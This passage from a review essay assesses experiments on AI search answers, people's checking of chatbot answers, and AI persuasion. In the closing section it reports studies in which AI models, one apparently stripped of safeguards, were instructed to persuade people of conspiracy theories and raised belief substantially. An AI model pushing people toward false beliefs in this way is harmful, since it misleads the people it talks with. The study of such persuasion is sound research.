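The next action after each search shows where the change came from. Readers opened an article from the list 52.9% of the time without AI answers and 32.1% of the time with them. When there was an AI answer, they also opened an article it cited 14.3% of the time. Follow-up searches rose from 10.4% to 21.6%. Some of these readers may have become curious about something in the answer, and others may have searched again because it didn't help, but the records don't distinguish between the two.

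About 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups, so the AI answers did not send readers away. But a newspaper's search page is a special case because every link leads to the same newspaper. On Google, only about two in five searches produce an Overview. Agarwal and Sen's estimate almost rules out a 29% increase in searching there, but a smaller increase is possible.

### When a displayed answer counts as reading

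Lee and colleagues also report much larger changes. By their main measure, readers with AI answers consumed 82% more information, covered a wider range of topics and had more topics in common. These results depend heavily on how items are counted. An article counts as one item when a reader opens it, while an AI answer counts as one item when it appears on the page, even if the reader scrolls past it.

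The table separates the two. "Widely read" topics are the 14 of 58 that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

| Measure | No AI answers | AI answers, counting opened articles only | AI answers, counting displayed answers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per reader | 1.36 | 1.44 | 2.48 |
| Items on widely read topics, per reader | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| Readers reached by a widely read topic | 36.9% | 35.1% | 55.4% |
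| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 4.61 | 5.55 |
| Group's reading on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 38.2% | 36.7% |

Displayed answers account for 98% of the increase in items on widely read topics. If only opened articles count, these topics reached slightly fewer readers than before.

Counting an AI answer as equal to an article also overstates the increase in reading. Readers in the AI group received an average of 126 words of AI answers and opened articles containing 1,827 words. The answers make up 42% of the items but about 6% of the words. Lee and colleagues report that total words rose by 14% and time on article and search pages by 20%. These figures are probably better measures of how much more people read than the 82%.

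The rule affects breadth in a less obvious way. The effective number of topics is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of a reader's items that falls on topic i. Reading equally about four topics gives 4, while a split of 90% and 10% between two topics gives about 1.4. Lee and colleagues assign each AI answer the average topic mix of the articles it cites. If an answer cites five articles on five different topics, a reader who merely has it on the screen scores 5, whereas a reader who opens one article on one topic scores 1.

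The difference in breadth remained when the researchers repeated the analysis with two randomly chosen items per reader, so it wasn't simply because the AI group had more items. A single answer can still contain several topics, however. The size of the increase depends mostly on how one measures breadth. It was 0.97 topics when the researchers estimated topics from the cited articles and 4.22 when they used the wording of the answers.

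The measure of overlap between readers has a similar problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two readers' topics rose from 0.026 without AI answers to 0.068 with them. But a pair scores zero if either reader has no items, and counting displayed answers leaves far fewer such readers in the AI group, where 89% had at least one item, compared with about 60% of the other group. Among pairs in which both readers had items, the averages would be about 0.070 and 0.086, an increase of roughly a fifth, whereas the average across all pairs more than doubled.

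Even without the answers, the study supports the finding that the articles people opened shifted somewhat away from the most popular topics, whose share fell from 41.1% to 38.2%. But this finding still depends on trusting the newspaper's randomization. The Post reports that it assigned readers without regard to their characteristics, but it has not disclosed the procedure, and the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day. That variation could matter in the weeks around a presidential election, when people's interest in news changes quickly. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for readers' earlier activity and the week of their first search, the results barely changed.

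### Slanted summaries on mock pages

The Post's records contain no opinions, so they can't show whether readers who saw the same topics came to think alike. For effects on opinion, researchers have mostly used pages they wrote themselves. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about one of four topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. (This is a different team from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, who tracked how Overviews change over time.)

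Each page had 12 results in random order: four emphasized benefits, four emphasized harms and four were neutral. A control group saw only the results. The other participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, at either the top or the middle of the page. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written it from the same results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. Participants then rated, for example, whether drinking raw milk was good or bad, how likely they were to drink it and whether they supported restrictions on its sale.

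Because the summaries added no facts to the page, any effect must come from which facts they repeated and how prominently. The table gives the effects as differences from the control group, in standard deviations. A positive number means a more favourable view of the product or practice.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use or consume it | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
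| Views on policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that AI summaries influenced all three outcomes, because a joint test of both summaries was significant each time. When tested separately, the summaries of benefits changed only attitudes. The difference in strength between the warnings and the summaries of benefits was not significant for any outcome, so the results don't show that warnings are more persuasive.

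Placement had a smaller effect. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle, again by a joint test. Top placement increased the shift by 0.17 SD for summaries of harms and by 0.10 SD for summaries of benefits, though the increase for benefits could be due to chance. Placement did not significantly affect intentions or policy views.

The experiment shows how much a one-sided summary can influence people when the page also presents both sides. A balanced Overview would presumably influence them less, so applying the result to Google requires knowing how often real Overviews are one-sided. The participants also had no question of their own. They looked at a page chosen for them, could not open any of the links, and typically finished the whole study in under five minutes. A parent deciding whether to give a child raw milk might read more carefully, or open several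 pages and reach a different view. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of working links is a limitation and say that they have since run a study with clickable results.

### AI-written history

Xu and colleagues slanted their summaries on purpose. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ordinary writing also affects opinions. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, as a liberal, or as a conservative. All the summaries were factually accurate.

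Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, historian and teacher | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary AI summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues describe the difference between averages of 3.47 and 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. This overstates the difference, which is only a tenth of a point and happens to fall across 3.5.

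The result is also rather fragile. When the researchers analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary AI summaries had no significant effect on any group. This could happen even if the overall effect is real, because effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. But a further analysis found moderate support for the summaries having no effect in each group, which is harder to reconcile with the overall result.

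The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can only compare GPT-4o with Wikipedia. If Wikipedia's summaries made readers slightly more conservative and GPT-4o's had no influence, the averages would look the same. The choice of events also matters. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, quotes Karell as saying that well-known events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, would probably have produced no effect because people already hold firm views about them. Unlike people who look up history on Google, the participants read a text with no search page around it and no other sources to compare it with.

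### Measuring clicks and beliefs in the same people

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining the two kinds of experiment. The researchers gave 261 people a medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and a working search engine. Participants typed their own searches and could open real web pages. They then answered the question yes or no, and the researchers compared their answers with the conclusions of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence.

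The researchers randomly assigned participants to see plain links, links with an AI overview above them, or both of these plus a chatbot that coached them in judging sources. The overview was deliberately wrong so that the researchers could detect people who relied on it. With plain links, 85.2% of participants opened at least one result, compared with 64.2% with the overview and 42.4% with the overview and the chatbot. The AI summary therefore reduced clicking in this experiment too, even though participants had a specific question to answer.

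Of the people who opened at least one result, 62.0% answered correctly, compared with 40.0% of those who opened none. People chose for themselves whether to open pages, so this difference may not mean that opening pages protects people from a wrong overview. The group sizes imply that about 86% of the people who opened nothing saw a wrong overview, compared with about 55% of those who opened something. The overview could have caused both the lack of clicks and the wrong answers. More careful people may also click more and answer better whatever is on the page.

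Bink and colleagues also asked participants for their answer only after the search, so they can compare groups but can't tell whether a participant who answered wrongly already believed that answer. Asking for a confidence rating before and after the search, as persuasion experiments do with sliders, would solve this, but it might make people more attentive to the question.

Researchers could use this design on Google itself with a browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's. They would ask participants to rate a set of claims, look the claims up with Overviews hidden for a random half, and then rate them again. However, participants would be researching someone else's questions. A study of beliefs about the things people look up on their own would have too few exposures, as a linked panel does, because a typical participant in Agarwal and Sen's experiment saw only about 40 Overviews in two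 weeks.

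## Whether people check less when an AI answers

In Bink and colleagues' experiment, fewer people opened a search result when the page included an AI overview. Clicks could fall even while more people compare one source with another, because a person who sees only a list of links has to open one to get an answer at all. If she opens a single page about traction for back pain and believes it, she has clicked without checking anything, while a person who reads the overview and then opens the same page has consulted two sources.

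### Clicks, checks and wrong answers

People who say that AI has reduced verification may mean that users click on fewer links, test answers less often, or accept more wrong answers. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone who remembers from school that ethanol boils at about 78°C can accept an assistant's correct answer without clicking on anything. A user can also check an answer on three websites and still be wrong because all three copied the same mistake.

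The fall in clicks is the best established of the three, since Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the Washington Post's records and Pew's panel data all show fewer clicks per search. But people also click for reasons other than checking an answer. Someone who reads that an octopus has three hearts may open a page because she likes octopuses, not because she doubts the number, and someone who wanted the time in Lisbon may have no reason to open anything.

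People may skip outside websites because the answer they already have is sufficient. An experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, described in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), gives this idea some support. In practical search tasks, people chose the best of several options with the help of either Google or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites and performed no worse.

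Clicks on an assistant's own references are a particularly poor measure of checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates for any platform in the study. The paper calls these verification rates, but they leave out people who check an answer by searching for it in a new tab. When Yazan and colleagues recorded every address that their participants visited, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages, so counting only those links would have missed almost all the checking.

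### Who checks a chatbot's answers

Yazan and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and kept 199 for the analysis. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, were wrong, and the other three were right. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first shown to recognize themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001. The chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, the subject of a later and more famous study.

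Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened Google results for the question, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the address of each tab they visited, but not what they read there. Participants could earn a bonus of £0.10 per question for accuracy.

| Source | Used on a typical question | Never used in six questions |
|---|---|---|
| Any outside page | 62% | 28% |
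| Ordinary website | 55% | 32% |
| Another AI tool or an AI search summary | 22% | 59% |
| Follow-up message to the chatbot | 22% | 60% |

Most participants did the same thing on all six questions, with 82 always opening an ordinary website and 63 never opening one. The other 54 opened one for some questions but not others. If everyone had decided afresh on each question, with a 55% chance of opening a website, about six people would have opened one every time and about two would never have done so.

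People described their behavior differently when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Only 33 said they always checked, while 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. These accounts may still be honest, because the researchers had picked questions that confuse chatbots, and a person who checks only doubtful answers may have found all six doubtful.

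Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people opened a website to check its answer, which suggests that they couldn't tell from the text which answers needed checking. People were somewhat more likely to open a website when they rated a question as hard for a chatbot.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. People with more trust opened other sources much less often, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that existing trust drives the decision to check. But they measured trust after the six questions, so checking could have lowered trust instead. Someone who looked up every answer would have found that the chatbot was often wrong, and might have rated chatbots as less trustworthy as a result.

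The 62% also doesn't measure how often people check in ordinary life. Participants had a search button on every page, and money depended on the answer. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install an extension. Some who stayed may have looked things up in a second browser window, which the extension would have missed.

The researchers also removed from the data anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This sensibly excludes people who click through a survey for the money, but it also excludes the people who rely on a chatbot most uncritically.

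Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot makes people check less. An older experiment on medical questions by Kim and colleagues did include a group without AI. According to Yazan and colleagues, people with AI access checked significantly less than people without it and gave less accurate answers. That study relied on participants' own reports of whether they had looked elsewhere. It also has the same problem as a comparison with plain search results, because people without AI had to look elsewhere if they didn't already know the answer.

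### What a warm style changes

The experiment was designed partly to test the effect of tone. For some participants, chosen at random, the chatbot gave the same facts but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants rated this version as warmer than the neutral one (5.66 versus 4.78 on a seven-point scale).

The warm style had no significant effect on whether people checked, but it made them agree with wrong answers more often. The coefficients imply that a typical participant, with everything else at its average, accepts about a third of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and about half of the warm one's. The warm style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.9 times.

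Warmth raised agreement by 0.72 on the log-odds scale when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.03) and by 0.66 when it was right (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues interpret this as an effect on wrong answers specifically, because only that result was statistically significant. But the two estimates are almost the same, so the simplest reading is that people agree a little more with a friendly chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Even that is uncertain, because the effect across all answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

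I would also expect a plain comparison of the two groups to be more convincing than the model.

The statistical model adjusts for trust, confidence and the perceived difficulty of each question, all of which participants rated after seeing the chatbot's answers. If a warm tone raised their trust, adjusting for trust would hide part of the tone's effect.

### Links and trust

Assistants often show links beside their answers, which makes checking easier. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether the links also make people more trusting. They showed passages from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The passages answered nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each passage was, and how willing they were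 to share it with a friend.

Some participants learned that AI had produced the passage, while others saw the same words presented as ordinary search results. People trusted the text less when they thought it came from AI. This result is less secure than the others because its significance changed when Li and Aral used a different statistical test.

Adding references and links to the AI passages raised trust as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. A bad link can put off only a reader who opens it or recognizes it as fake, so the most likely explanation is that most readers took the presence of links as a sign of quality and didn't check them. The effect was significant for three of the nine queries, including the one on inflation, but not for those on vaccines, healthcare or climate change.

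According to the paper's abstract, such designs can increase trust in inaccurate information. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because Li and Aral varied the references but not the passages. Participants trusted a text more when it had false citations, but Li and Aral did not test whether citations made them believe a false statement.

The records of clicks and time again show that clicks are a poor measure of doubt. References raised trust, but they also led people to click more and spend longer on the results than people who saw AI text without references. Among all participants who saw AI results, those with more trust clicked more but spent less time. A researcher who counted each click as a check would conclude that more trusting people were more careful.

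Warnings did lower trust. When Li and Aral colored the phrases the model was unsure about, people trusted the whole passage less. They also trusted it less when other colors marked the phrases the model was confident about. The coloring was meant to direct readers to the doubtful parts, but it seems to have made them warier of the whole passage.

### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured more directly whether people accept wrong answers. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", and contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, and stays in charge of the reasoning.

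The experiments use puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On each puzzle, the chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

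People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Without a chatbot, people got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, and the usual mistake is the tempting answer. Many of those counted as following wrong advice would probably have given the same answer unaided.

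Accuracy is a better guide, because it allows a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

| Situation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to a wrong chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, averaged over everyone who had access, including those who did not consult it. If access made no difference on the puzzles where people did not consult the chatbot, accuracy fell by about 27 points where they did (14.3 divided by 0.528). People with access were also more confident in their answers (77.0%, versus 65.3% for those without), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

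In one further experiment, Shaw and Nave put participants under time pressure. In another, they paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Both changes affected scores, but people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

This is good evidence that people accept wrong answers from an AI, but weaker evidence that they surrender their judgment, because Shaw and Nave recorded answers and not the reasoning behind them. The record is the same whether a participant copies the chatbot's answer at once or works at the puzzle for a minute, arrives at 10 cents and then sees the chatbot agree. The first experiment also had no group that got the same bad advice from a person or a textbook. Seven puzzles are far from enough to establish the researchers' larger claim, relayed by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI now influences decisions as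 much as intuition and deliberation do.

### Memory, effort and learning

People who worry about reduced checking often cite research on cognitive offloading, most of which didn't measure checking. In the best-known example, which predates AI assistants, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) ran several experiments on how well people remember facts they expect to be able to look up. In one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered them better than those who believed it would save them.

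Another of their experiments tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. After a block of difficult trivia, participants named the colors that words appeared in, and they were slower for computer-related words than for general ones. This suggested that the computer-related words were already on their minds and distracted them. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* describes a 2018 replication that found no significant difference despite having enough participants to detect one. The replicators worked without the original materials, which the original team did not supply. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the attempt as failed, with p = 0.45 after the replicators pooled both rounds of data.

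The failure concerns the color-naming task, so it does not refute the experiment on saved and erased statements. Gong and Yang (2024) pooled later studies in *Google effects on memory* and found that people with less knowledge are more susceptible to such effects. But even a solid result about memory would be weak evidence about how often people check. Someone who forgets a fact because she can look it up may look it up more often than someone who relies on memory.

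Recent experiments on AI have measured effort and learning, with results that seem to conflict. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some with help from GPT-5. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

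| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. To exclude people who could not do fractions, the researchers removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with an assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The test removed 41 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested people before the assistant appeared and removed about 12% of each group. The gap between the groups in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6. The effect on performance appeared in all three experiments,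 but the effect on persistence is less certain.

These findings don't show whether people check an AI's answers, because the assistant had the correct solutions in its instructions. A participant who checked would have found nothing to correct.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI can help people learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half of the sessions allowed AI. Students in those sessions scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include the roughly one third of students who were allowed to use AI but did not.

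A difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues' participants could have the assistant solve the problems they were meant to practice on. Contractor and Reyes's students faced a test of their own understanding, and they used AI most often to explain concepts. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. In both studies, people who used AI for explanations or hints tended to do better later than people who had it do the work, although participants chose for themselves how to use it.

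*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) interprets shorter study times and poorer retention in mathematics as cognitive surrender across a whole population. Here too, the outcome measured is what students know, not whether they check what an AI tells them.

| Study | Main outcome | Did it record checking? | Group without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Checking and agreement | Yes, as pages visited | No |
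| Li and Aral | Trust | Only clicks and time | No, but some people thought the text was not from AI |
| Shaw and Nave | Accuracy and acceptance | No | Yes |
| Sparrow, Liu and Wegner | Memory | No | Not applicable |
| Liu and colleagues | Performance and persistence | No | Yes |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learning | Only time spent reading and searching | Yes |

### When checking misleads

People who check more do not always end up with more accurate beliefs. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge recent news articles and encouraged a random group to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. Encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points, or 19%, more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

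In a second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their answer to false. A third experiment repeated this with the same articles three to six months after publication, when fact-checks had had time to appear, and found a similar effect. Neither experiment had a group that judged the article twice without searching, so second thoughts could account for part of the change, though they could not explain the result of the first experiment.

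Aslett and colleagues suspect that people who search for an unusual false claim mostly find other unreliable sites that repeat it. In a fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's search results, and those who got lower-quality results were more likely to believe the false articles. The problem may therefore be limited to claims that reliable outlets haven't covered. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people lowered their average credibility rating of misleading videos from 2.2 to 1.9 after searching the internet.

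The number of ordinary web pages that Yazan and colleagues' participants opened did not predict whether they answered correctly either. The choice of questions may explain this. The researchers chose questions on which sources disagree, and for one of them, about plant diversity in South America, a Wikipedia article supported the wrong answer. People who consulted additional AI tools were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted them more than usual, so they may have been better at this kind of task to begin with.

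Checking or mere suspicion can also lead people to reject a correct answer. In Yazan and colleagues' model, a typical participant rejects about a quarter of the neutral chatbot's correct answers. Participants who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot were especially likely to reject correct answers. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode 7.3% of the correct answers they asked for.

Whether a habit of checking helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Let e be the share of its answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that checking corrects, and r the share of right answers that checking leads people to reject. Checking increases the number of correct beliefs only if

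e × c > (1 − e) × r

An experiment full of wrong answers can make checking look more useful than it is in ordinary use. Suppose that checking corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. If the assistant is wrong half the time, as in these experiments, checking 100 answers corrects 25 and spoils 2.5. If it is wrong 5% of the time, checking 100 answers corrects 2.5 and spoils 4.75. These numbers are invented, and the comparison counts all mistakes equally, although one mistake about a drug dose can matter more than many about trivia.

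### Whether checking has declined

The evidence above does not establish that people are checking answers less over time. Most of it compares people in different conditions during the same few weeks. AI answers reduce clicks on search pages, and wrong AI answers mislead many people who receive them, but we can't infer from either finding whether people checked fewer answers in 2026 than in 2023. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same behavior on several dates, with comparable people and questions.

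A change in what people ask can look like a change in how careful they are. Suppose a woman asks an assistant ten hard questions one year and checks five of the answers. The next year she asks ten hard questions and thirty easy ones, and checks the answers to five of the hard ones and three of the easy ones. Her rate of checking has fallen from 50% to 20%, although she is as careful with hard questions as before and checks more answers in total.

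The assistants also change. Yazan and colleagues first planned to take their questions from a public set that AI models had answered badly, but found that current models got most of them right. If assistants make fewer mistakes, people may be sensible to check less. A study that tracked only how often people check could not distinguish this from growing carelessness, so it would also need to record how often they accept wrong answers.

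Yazan and colleagues measured each participant's behavior over only six questions. Participants sent the chatbot fewer messages as the session went on, but they were as likely to open a website on later questions as on earlier ones. The session averaged about 20 minutes, which is too short to show a habit forming. Surveys add only reports from a single point in time. Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reported double-checking AI answers to a moderate degree, and some chatbot users in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) described double-checking as routine.

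Researchers could fill much of the gap by repeating a version of Bink and colleagues' experiment every year with new participants. Some participants would get plain links and others an AI answer, which would be wrong for a random part of the sample. The researchers would count how many people in each group consulted a second source, so that opening one page to find an answer would not count as checking it. The difference between the groups would show how the AI answer affects checking, and yearly changes within each group would show whether people were becoming less careful with AI, with everything they read, or with neither.

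## Experiments built around a single conversation

Most of the chatbots in the experiments on checking only answered questions. To measure how much an assistant can change people's views when it argues for a position, researchers usually give each participant one conversation with it and ask the same rating question before and after. Velez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from this design.

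### How a session works

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a typical version in Britain. A session on one of their ten policy questions goes roughly like this:

1. The participant rates a policy position on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers average the three ratings.
2. Software randomly assigns the participant to a persuader, or to a control conversation in which ChatGPT talks about something unrelated to politics.
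3. The two exchange text messages in turn. The participant can leave after two turns, and the conversation stops after ten. A typical persuasive conversation lasts six turns and 14 minutes.
4. The participant rates the same position again.
5. Months later, the researchers invite everyone back for another rating.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation, adjusted for their initial ratings. Many studies stop at step 4.

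Software can run many such sessions at once, so samples can be very large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, enough to compare models and instructions. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues gave that instruction to every AI persuader in their experiments on attitudes. Their results therefore describe an assistant told to persuade and using the best method known, which is very different from an assistant answering someone's question about pensions.

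### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, human persuaders and AI models argued for the same policy positions. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI, but anyone who received a 294-word reply in under a second would have had little doubt that it came from an AI.

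Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online. Others had finished in about the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. A third group consisted of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary recruits could win up to £1,000.

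| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

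For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. (In the analysis the researchers used to judge the coaching, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points and not 4.6, so the figures in the table depend somewhat on the statistical model.)

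Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same pace and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable claims it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 without the limit and 12 with it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%, so inaccurate claims seem to have persuaded people too.

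The explanation is plausible, but the speed limit doesn't test it cleanly. The limit made the AI's messages shorter and slower and also made it seem more human, so any of these changes could matter. The coached debaters are also hard to account for this way. According to the published figures, coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% rise, so they must have made between four and five. They matched the slowed-down AI with less than half as many claims, which suggests that they were doing something else well.

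The rules of the chat also limited the human persuaders, who could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to keep people from copying AI-written messages, but a real campaign worker could have a folder of prepared answers. The results are good evidence that AI is more persuasive than people who compose every message live, but weaker evidence that it is more persuasive than a well-equipped team of campaign texters.

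### Donations and social media posts

Donating money requires participants to give something up, unlike moving a slider to report an opinion. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

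The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is rather imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve instead of using the approach from the policy conversations. They did this because earlier work had found that information-dense conversations, which are so effective at changing attitudes, do less to produce political action. It had also found that a conversation's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be unrelated. If so, ranking assistants by how far they move people's answers on a slider may not predict which would raise the most money or get the most people to sign a petition.

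Experiments on conspiracy theories have produced an even sharper contrast between outcomes. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 3,996 Americans. (All three researchers behind *Just the Facts* worked on it, and an earlier version is titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.) Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them an AI that argued for or against it.

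In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard arguments for their theory and fell by 12.1 among those who heard arguments against it. Ordinary GPT-4o produced similar changes. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, the rise shrank to 4.6 points, but the fall was still 11.0.

None of these experiments had a control group that talked about something else. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment is still reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other. It is less certain how much of the gap came from ratings rising in one group and how much from ratings falling in the other. If ratings would have drifted up by two points without any arguments, the true effects would be a rise of 11.6 points and a fall of 14.1. The researchers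 left out a control group because earlier control groups had shown almost no change, and the one in *Just the Facts* also suggests that the drift is small.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. The table shows the results when the researchers told each of four models to argue for the theory.

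| Model | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 (not significant) |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it. The other three models raised belief a great deal when arguing for the theory but had little clear effect on what people would post. Arguments against the theory lowered belief by 17 to 25 points with those three models. Across all four, they reduced the share of people who would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and increased the share who would post against it by 22.2.

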